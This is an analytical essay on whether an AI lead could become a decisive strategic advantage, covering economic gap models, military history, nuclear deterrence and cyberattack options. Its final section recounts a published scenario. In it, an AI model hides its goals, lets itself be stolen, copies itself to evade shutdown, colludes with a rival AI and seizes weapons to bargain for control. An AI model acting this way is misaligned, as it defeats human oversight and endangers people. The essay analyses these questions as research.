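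Let x, z and h be the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y the gap in income per person. Each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0.69 means twice as much, 2.3 ten times and 4.6 a hundred times. The yearly changes are

change in x = φ + λ₁x + βz

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z

change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The first term in each equation is a temporary head start. The λ terms describe how the size of a gap affects its growth. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. If λ₁ is positive, the technology gap is self-reinforcing because better AI helps the leader improve its AI.

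The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns how to improve AI by using it widely (β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The income gap y is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps if investment responds quickly, but takes longer to open if investment responds slowly.

Hardware can hold the process back, because the leader can't learn from AI that it lacks the chips to run. When the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, an added term slows deployment, and the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation and in the calculation of income.

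With ample hardware, the gaps fade after the head start only if two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Under the second condition, the product of the two fading rates must exceed the product of the two feedbacks. If it doesn't, a lead can grow even though each gap would fade on its own.

### A lead that grows without self-improving AI

In Sytsma's example of this, the flywheel case, each of the three gaps would fade at 0.2 a year by itself, and both feedbacks are 0.9. The fading rates of the technology and deployment gaps multiply to 0.04 and the feedbacks to 0.81, so the condition fails by a factor of 20. If those two gaps are equal, each loses 0.2 of its size a year by itself and gains 0.9 of its size from the other, so both grow at a rate of 0.7 a year and double in about a year.

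Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two technology levels. If the gap doubled every year, a leader that started with technology 1.5 times as good would have technology 2.25 times as good after one year, about 5 times as good after two and more than 600 times as good after four. With a fixed difference in exponential growth rates, the ratio would instead grow by the same factor each year.

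In Sytsma's full model, hardware soon limits the leader's growth. With his parameters, the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap almost from the start. The leader can then expand its useful deployment only as fast as its income pays for hardware, and the gaps double about every four and a half years instead of every year. If the head start lasts six months and then stops abruptly, his equations imply that with ample hardware the leader would be a hundred times as rich as the follower after about three and a half years. With the hardware limit, this would take about 13 years.

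A hardware shortage doesn't always close the gap, because the richer bloc can pay to end its shortage faster. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. When hardware is scarce, the lead grows if βμ exceeds λ₁(λ₃ + μ), assuming that technology and hardware gaps would otherwise fade. In the flywheel case, where μ is 0.1, the lead grows because βμ is 0.09 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.02.

In another of his cases, the stable gap, whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on hardware. All three gaps fade at 0.15 a year, with feedbacks of 0.2 and 0.4. With ample hardware the lead would grow, because the product of the feedbacks (0.08) exceeds the product of the fading rates (0.0225). With scarce hardware it halves about every 30 years, slowly enough that someone who watched it for a decade could easily mistake it for a permanent advantage.

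### How fast a technology gap could feed itself

The results depend heavily on λ₁, for which Sytsma uses a range from −0.30 to 0.50 a year. The negative end comes from estimates of how quickly the knowledge gained from research loses its value, usually about 15 percent a year. No historical case could supply the positive end, so he derives it in four steps:

1. According to Eth and Davidson, recent progress in AI software is equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, which is 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale.
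2. Automating AI research might speed this up three- to sixfold. Sytsma uses four, which means 4.2 a year of additional progress.
3. He assumes that only half of software progress counts towards the technology gap, which leaves 2.1.
4. He assumes that only a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap after the follower has imitated what it can, which leaves about 0.53. He rounds this down to 0.5.

Estimates that algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of AI progress give some support to the assumption of one half. Sytsma gives no evidence for the quarter. The limit would be about 0.2 if a tenth of the speed-up remained, and about 1 if half remained.

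His calculation of λ₁ also doesn't match how he uses it. The four steps give a difference in speed, with the leader gaining 0.5 a year on the follower whatever the size of the gap. But the model multiplies λ₁ by the gap, so a leader that is further ahead pulls away faster.

Suppose the leader starts 1.65 times ahead, which is a gap of 0.5, and there is no other feedback. A constant gain of 0.5 a year puts it 20 times ahead after five years and about 245 times after ten. If 0.5 is instead multiplied by the gap, the leader is about 440 times ahead after five years, and after ten years the ratio has 33 digits. (For gaps smaller than a factor of 2.7, the multiplication gives slower growth than the constant gain, so the error doesn't always favour the leader.)

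Sytsma acknowledges that his equations are an approximation. He writes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large size.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. He drew most parameters at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely. The parameter for learning from deployment, for instance, could be anywhere from 0 to 1. He tested head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with both fast and slow investment.

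A head start in this model is a period in which the leader pulls further ahead of the follower for external reasons, so a longer one creates a larger gap. Before any feedback, in an average draw, a three-month head start makes the leader's technology about 13 percent better than the follower's, and a 24-month head start makes it 2.7 times as good. A six-month head start doesn't mean that the follower is six months behind. The model contains only the gaps, not how fast either bloc is progressing, so it can't be used to calculate how many months behind the follower is.

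| Head start | Gap fades, fast / slow investment | Hundredfold income gap, fast investment | Hundredfold income gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

Making the head start eight times longer raises the share of runs with a hundredfold income gap by 16 to 20 percentage points, but it hardly changes how often the gap fades. This is because in the equations, the size of a gap affects how soon it becomes extreme but not whether it grows.

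In the remaining runs, the gap is growing but hasn't reached a hundredfold after 20 years. The leader's income is on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. These runs count as decisive under Sytsma's definition because the feedback favours the leader, but few governments would consider a 30 percent income gap after two decades a defeat.

But if a leader with a hundred times the follower's output put a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output on hardware every year. To reach that gap from equality within 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower each year. That is close to explosive growth, which *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines as growth of more than 30 percent a year for the whole world economy.

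An earlier model, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), produced growth advantages of that size. Economies where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce were growing at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045 than economies that used AI only as a tool. Partial automation brought much smaller gains. A follower that automated its own research a little later would presumably not stay at such a disadvantage for 20 years.

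### What produced the extreme gaps

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only 2 through the flywheel alone, because most flywheels soon run short of hardware. Sytsma's article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology took as little as three years.

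These figures depend heavily on the range he chose for λ₁. Five eighths of the range from −0.30 to 0.50 lies above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-reinforcing technology from the start, which always makes the gap grow in this model. About 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The sign of λ₁ therefore mattered far more than the length of the head start.

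If the range had ended at 0.1, only a quarter of the runs would have had self-reinforcing technology. The shares in the table depend on this choice of range, so they are not probabilities that a real lead will become decisive. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but put the chance of self-reinforcement at one in five would expect a hundredfold gap about 20 percent of the time instead of 51 percent.

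In the hardware runs, an economic lead can arise without an intelligence explosion, but this rarely happens, even with feedbacks drawn from a very generous range.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. In the first, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to build more infrastructure. In the second, ecosystem containment, the follower and its partners use technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each policy prevented within the 20 years.

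| Policy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but his figures support this only in part. When technology is self-reinforcing, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it starts early, and roughly half as many if it starts at a fivefold gap. But at a fivefold gap, strong denial still prevents about four times as many as weak denial. When technology is not self-reinforcing, strong denial works almost equally well over a range of early starting points.

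The poor results against self-reinforcing technology also reflect how he defined the policies. Even strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06 a year, so a λ₁ of 0.3 falls to 0.24 and the technology gap still reinforces itself. A measure that stopped the leader's automated research, such as cutting off most of its computing power, would have a much larger effect than anything in the table. It is doubtful that a follower could impose such a measure on a richer bloc, because it would need to control something the leader couldn't get elsewhere.

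### Assumptions that favour the leader or the follower

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so a bloc can keep raising its output by running more AI. Sytsma also checks what happens if AI is a good but imperfect substitute. Extra AI labour then adds less to income while people still do much of the work, but this effect disappears as AI takes over that work, so the outcome is delayed but not changed.

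But his check doesn't cover jobs that need people no matter how much AI is available. By the same formula, if AI and human labour are poor substitutes, more AI labour eventually adds almost nothing, because the economy is short of people. A leader could then have a vast advantage in AI but only a moderate one in income. This could well apply in the early years of a takeoff, before robots can do most physical work.

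Keeping the parameters constant for 20 years is another strong assumption, especially for a takeoff. Diffusion at Gan's baseline rate comes to about 1.3 a year on Sytsma's scale, but the technology gap in Sytsma's model never fades faster than 0.3 a year. For two equally equipped rivals in Gan's takeoff, the equivalent of λ₁ rises from about −0.9 to about 8 a year within 18 months. Sytsma's range is too narrow at both ends to describe such a takeoff, and a single value can't describe a gap that first shrinks and then grows.

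The two blocs in Sytsma's model don't trade goods or services with each other, so the model leaves out Davidson's first objection. It also assumes that the bloc ahead in technology is ahead in deployment and hardware too. Current AI use suggests that a country can lead in one of these without leading in the others. Anthropic (2025) found that use of its AI rises strongly with national income. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would predict, and Canada's was 2.9 times. This supports the view that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. But Singapore's high use of an American product also means that a country can benefit from a lead it doesn't hold.

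*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the American and Chinese economies. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead in output as long as AI assists human workers. China gains ground once AI can produce things independently, because its AI agents quickly grow in number and ability. Sytsma also thinks China's ability to build infrastructure and deploy AI widely could give it an advantage without the best models. The feedbacks in his model could therefore favor the country that is behind in AI.

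There is little sign so far that a hardware advantage widens the technology gap. Abiri points out that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet has not gained a durable lead in capability. If the US advantage in deployment were also tenfold, then at the average value of β in Sytsma's simulations, that advantage alone would more than triple the US technology lead every year. The measured lags of four to eight months show no such growth.

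This suggests that the feedback from deployment to better AI is currently much weaker than the middle of Sytsma's range. Without that feedback, neither the flywheel nor the hardware moat can turn a head start into a growing lead. The model may still hold for the AI it describes, which can replace all human labour and may learn far more from its work than present systems do.

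## How large a gap, held for how long, would be decisive

A leader gains a decisive strategic advantage only if the capability gap is large enough for it to win and lasts long enough for it to act. Bostrom's definition covers only the size of the advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the leader be able to keep its position indefinitely. The gap itself does not have to last that long. For example, if a leader disarms its rivals within three months, its position no longer depends on how good their AI would have been in the fourth month.

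### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo takes his 30-year figure from military history and scales it down to 0.3 to 3 years for a takeoff 10 to 100 times as fast. He borrows the Elo system used to compare chess players, in which someone rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been in 1910. He believes that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier.

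Much of his evidence concerns weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he means roughly that one new ship could have defeated all the old ones together. Planes in a dogfight with aircraft 30 years older would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He also points to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced countries beat much larger empires. He says he is not a historian but feels fairly confident.

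The ratings also give rough odds for a lead of six months. Suppose 30 years are worth 400 points and every year counts the same. The table shows how likely the leader would be to beat the rest of the world combined if everyone else were six months behind. (Kokotajlo does not make this calculation himself.)

| Pace compared with the industrial era | Six months equal | Rating advantage | Chance of winning |
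|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 years | 67 points | 59% |
| 30 times | 15 years | 200 points | 76% |
| 100 times | 50 years | 667 points | 98% |

At the slow end of his range, the leader is only slightly more likely to win than lose. Even at 30 times the industrial pace, it would have a one in four chance of losing, and few governments would start a world war at those odds.

Weapons also depend on the economy around them. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a critic argued that the Germany of 1939 could not have conquered the Europe of 1910, because the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Germany got such goods from the Soviet Union until 1941, but tsarist Russia had none to offer. Kokotajlo replied that Germany would have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its economy within a year or two and gone on to conquer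 the world, but the critic still expected the tanks to run out of fuel.

An AI leader would probably be in a worse position than Germany in the thought experiment, which arrives with tanks and trained crews. The leader would keep its normal suppliers, but at first it would have only designs for future weapons. It would be more like a country in 1910 that receives the blueprints of 1939 and has to build everything in 1910 factories. That country would have enough time if its rivals needed 30 years to catch up. An AI leader six months ahead would not, unless AI also made construction much faster.

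A large technological lead can also win battles without bringing control. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, so the technological gap was close to the 30 years in Kokotajlo's argument. The United States removed the Taliban government within months and lost the war 20 years later. An AI leader might do better with machines that could police an occupied country, but it would also have to build them.

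Rivals could also join forces. Kokotajlo thinks that countries can agree on an embargo more easily than they can share AI research, which he thinks depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He adds that a successful alliance would itself count as a project and could gain the decisive advantage. Christiano thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data, in which case an alliance could look much like today's world economy. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power drove most progress at the frontier, which supports Christiano's view. But alliances take time to form. The one that defeated Germany took more than two years to form after the invasion of Poland. To counter a six-month lead, an alliance would have to exist before takeoff began.

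### The American nuclear monopoly

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the most powerful weapon in history, and it did not take over the world.

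This fits Kokotajlo's rule, because four years is far less than 30. But nuclear weapons were an unusually abrupt advance. One view in the discussion around *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that a four-year lead in them would be decisive but a two-year lead probably would not.

Critics of that view point out that the United States had few bombs during its monopoly. As late as 1948 it had fewer than 100, and by one account only about a dozen, most of them unusable. Each was about as powerful as 20,000 tonnes of TNT, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters. Mass production began only around 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

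The United States built bombs slowly partly by choice, since a country bent on conquest would have built them faster. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said American leaders did not want to start another war and believed the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested that the country pursue a decisive advantage, but it did not. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the United States first tried to lock in its nuclear advantage by enlarging its stockpile, then moved towards deterrence as the gap narrowed.

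AI differs from bombs in that a developer can immediately copy a finished model as many times as its chips allow. An AI leader would therefore have its new workforce from the first day and would lack only what that workforce had yet to build.

### Countries, companies and captured governments

Christiano accepts a version of the historical argument for countries but not for companies. In a comment quoted in Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead in technology and easily win a war, and he expects this to take less time as progress speeds up. But he thinks a company that refuses to sell its inventions would fall behind, because it gives up income that its competitors spend on more research. If a company somehow had more computing power than all its rivals combined, it would account for so much of the world's spending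 that he would call it a coalition of states.

Kokotajlo suggested that a government could avoid the money problem by taxing the whole economy to pay for a secret project. He also defends the company scenario in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, replying that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines AI systems taking over a company, which then takes over the American government without going to war, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", helped by its technology.

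This changes which gap matters, because the company's AI has to outwit officials, voters and security services. They may be no more capable than they are today, but they can ask a rival company's AI for advice. A company six months behind could perhaps expose such a plan even if it could not win the research race.

Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review proposed an upper limit based on economic size, since an AI system that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by military force alone. A lower limit is harder to find, because people have come to rule large countries through persuasion but nobody has ever ruled the world.

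### Four months to act

With a six-month lead and a two-month rise in capability, the gap stays at its full size for four months. If half that gap is enough to win, and capability rises at a steady rate, the gap is large enough for six months.

Four months is too short for ordinary military procurement. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). To build one in four months, a navy would have to work 33 times as fast.

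The Cipher Brief (2026), a national security outlet, calls America's current lead of a few months over China effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and a system that people trust in operations. They need clean data, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to older equipment not designed for AI. Most military AI systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would quickly cut. Estes thinks that once models are good enough, the side that puts them to use faster can make up for a three-month gap. A country that is behind in AI could therefore still have the stronger army.

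Better AI would shorten some of this work much more than the rest. Suppose a weapons programme takes five years, half of it for design and planning and half for building, testing and training. If AI cut design and planning time to zero, the programme would still take two and a half years. To finish in four months, the leader would also have to build, test and train 7.5 times as fast.

The historical argument has the same problem. A country with a 30-year lead could fight a five-year war and use up only a sixth of its lead. With a lead of 0.3 years, the war would have to end within 18 days to use up no more than that share. For the proportional rule to hold, factories and armies would have to speed up as much as research does. This may happen once robots build robots, but in a takeoff that begins with software, research speeds up first.

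Defenders also need time. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into an advantage faster than other states can adapt to it, which would open dangerous windows of vulnerability. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a country that takes a decade to modify its nuclear forces might be unable to keep up with new ways of defeating them. But some countermeasures are quick and cheap, and don't require AI as good as the leader's. A country can hide its mobile missile launchers under netting, move them more often or build decoys.

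### Actions that need little new hardware

A leader short of time would look for methods that use equipment already in place, most obviously cyberattacks. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleague Nikita Lalwani consider them perhaps the most plausible way to prevent nuclear retaliation. Even if a bunker 700 metres underground is safe from missiles, hackers may be able to break into the networks that connect the leadership with its weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. A leader could do much of this work before the gap is at its widest.

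This method's weakness is that the attacker can't fully test it on the real target. Cyberattacks have also rarely had a large effect in wars, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, and even states with strong hacking abilities find it hard to do severe damage to a chosen target. That record comes from human hackers, so it is weaker evidence of what AI much better at hacking could do.

Another quick method is to make better use of existing intelligence. Lalwani and Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. AI could search this material for mobile launchers without any new satellites, and other countries might not notice the breakthrough. A network of sensors across the oceans or a huge missile defence system would be visible during construction, so rivals would have time to respond.

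Persuasion also needs little hardware, but its effects depend on people. Even if an AI system wins over a minister in an afternoon, the ministry may take months to act.

| Method | New equipment | Warning for rivals | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on command networks | Little | Possibly none | The attacker can't test it fully |
| Searching existing data for mobile launchers | Little | Possibly none | Decoys, netting and frequent moves |
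| Persuasion and political influence | Little | Some | Institutions act slowly |
| Tracking every submarine | Sensors and underwater drones across the oceans | Clear | Sound and radio waves reveal little under water |
| Missile defence | Many new interceptors | Clear | Time to build it |

Only the first three look feasible in four months, unless AI speeds up construction a great deal.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

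A leader that can act in time may still face nuclear retaliation. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to survive a nuclear attack and answer with a devastating one. Winter-Levy points out that the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, even though the American economy is about 15 times as large and American conventional forces are far superior. A capability gap that would win any conventional war is therefore not decisive against a nuclear power.

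To remove this obstacle, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the rival's leadership off from them, or shoot down the missiles. Near-complete success would not be enough, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If the rival had ten submarines at sea and the leader had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten would be about 60 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, the leader would need a 99.9 percent chance for each submarine.

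*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let π be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the attempt. The strike is worth making only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose retaliation would do the attacker 100 units of harm and the attempt itself would do 1. With the 60 percent chance of success from the submarine example, the prize would have to be worth 68 units, or about two thirds of the harm from retaliation. With a 99 percent chance, a prize worth 2 units is enough. The last few steps towards certainty therefore matter a great deal, and they are the hardest to verify because nobody can rehearse a first strike. Lalwani doubts that a president would stake the country on an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons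 were.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may improve so continuously that no single step brings a decisive advantage. In their example, a leader at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. They also cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, strength in war depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and robotics is progressing too slowly to supply them quickly.

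Continuous progress makes a decisive advantage unlikely only if the progress is also fairly slow. A leader with a six-month head start is 15 levels ahead if it has been gaining 2.5 levels a month, but only six levels ahead if it has been gaining one.

Followers can also cut the lead short. A rival that can't steal the leader's model could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed basing stability on this threat, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would hold back because it expects the others to disable any project that gets too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a system could last, since it would not stop progress in algorithms and chips. If projects became hard to hack, missiles would be the only way to disable them, and a mistaken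 belief about what was in a data centre could start a war.

A rival that sees the gap coming may act before it opens. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government might accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid losing its sovereignty. Lawfare likewise expects countries to take great risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike. They could let AI make launch decisions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Automating the decision would make retaliation more certain but would also make an accidental war more likely.

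Aschenbrenner predicts, in a line quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". The best argument for his view is that everything we know about hiding submarines and protecting networks comes from a contest between human engineers. Winter-Levy concedes that AI might find methods nobody can foresee. If AI produced decades of military technology within a year, that technology could be used against submarines that navies had designed to last for decades, and rivals might learn of a software breakthrough too late.

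*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* goes further and argues that the loser of a race to human-level AI has no credible second strike, so waiting would not protect it. But this assumes that the winner will dominate in every field, which defenders of deterrence dispute.

The leader might not have to strike. A rival could give in if it believes, even wrongly, that its weapons are exposed. This reduces the gap required, but it is a dangerous way to win because a frightened nuclear power may prepare to launch at the first ambiguous warning.

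Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes experts who disagree about whether such AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of mass destruction. If it mainly spread those means, a follower could deter the leader without catching up, because the follower would need only enough capability to do unacceptable damage.

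Deterrence therefore makes the gap needed for a decisive advantage much larger, but a very fast takeoff could still produce a gap that large. Winter-Levy expects some limits to remain even then, because AI can't change the laws of physics and because states take a long time to test new technology and update their plans. The laws of physics are the more dependable limit, since a state that feared losing its lead could skip much of the testing.

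Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that an intelligence explosion could open a very large gap. They reply that it would also raise the risk of people losing control of their AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage, though AI systems might.

### When the rivals are AI systems

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld's variation on *AI 2027* for AI Futures Project, describes such a contest. An American company is one month ahead of two domestic competitors and more than six months ahead of the best Chinese company. Its newest model, Agent-4, is better than any person at AI research and hacking, and it secretly pursues its own goals. When it expects its developers to find out, it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The Chinese company's AI also has its own goals, and the two systems work together. Within about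 a month, China has overtaken the United States.

The American government shuts Agent-4 down, but the AI has already placed copies of itself elsewhere. It spreads more copies online and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. It gains control of many of their weapons, some by hacking and some because desperate leaders hand them over. This takes weeks and requires almost no new hardware, because Agent-4 uses other people's data centres, drones and missiles.

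Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent. They have not broken into any country's nuclear command system. They can't wait for better odds, because the United States has far more chips and its remaining AI, Elara-3, will soon be much more capable than they are. They therefore threaten war and offer a deal in which the Chinese AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3, which is loyal to its developers, gets the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

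Two parties with a one-in-ten chance of winning everything thus get three quarters of space. Elara-3 agrees to this because a war would kill many of the people it wants to protect, while its opponents care little about Earth. The opponents also have less to fear from retaliation than a government would, since they expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side wanting above all to survive. An AI system willing to gamble could gain a great deal from a position far short of a decisive advantage.

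AI systems might also find it easier than states or companies to form a coalition. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the two AIs combine hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves into one organisation soon after they meet. They stay together because neither can seize power alone. The final deal is harder to secure, since Elara-3 could soon become strong enough to break it. The AIs plan to enforce it through a new AI that runs on most of the world's AI chips, but producing suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until those are ready, governments must switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. If superhuman designers would need that long, a six-month lead is too short for any plan that depends on replacing the world's chips.

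The scenario is one of many possible paths. Veld thinks the deal could also plausibly collapse into world war, and he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the scenario's events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

Veld thinks a loyal AI benefits from human support and from having the truth on its side, while a disloyal one can break laws, harm people and act without permission. In his view, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally would have succeeded given more time before Elara-3 overtook them. They were already ahead in hacking and had access to weapons in many countries, but the American advantage in chips meant their lead would not last.
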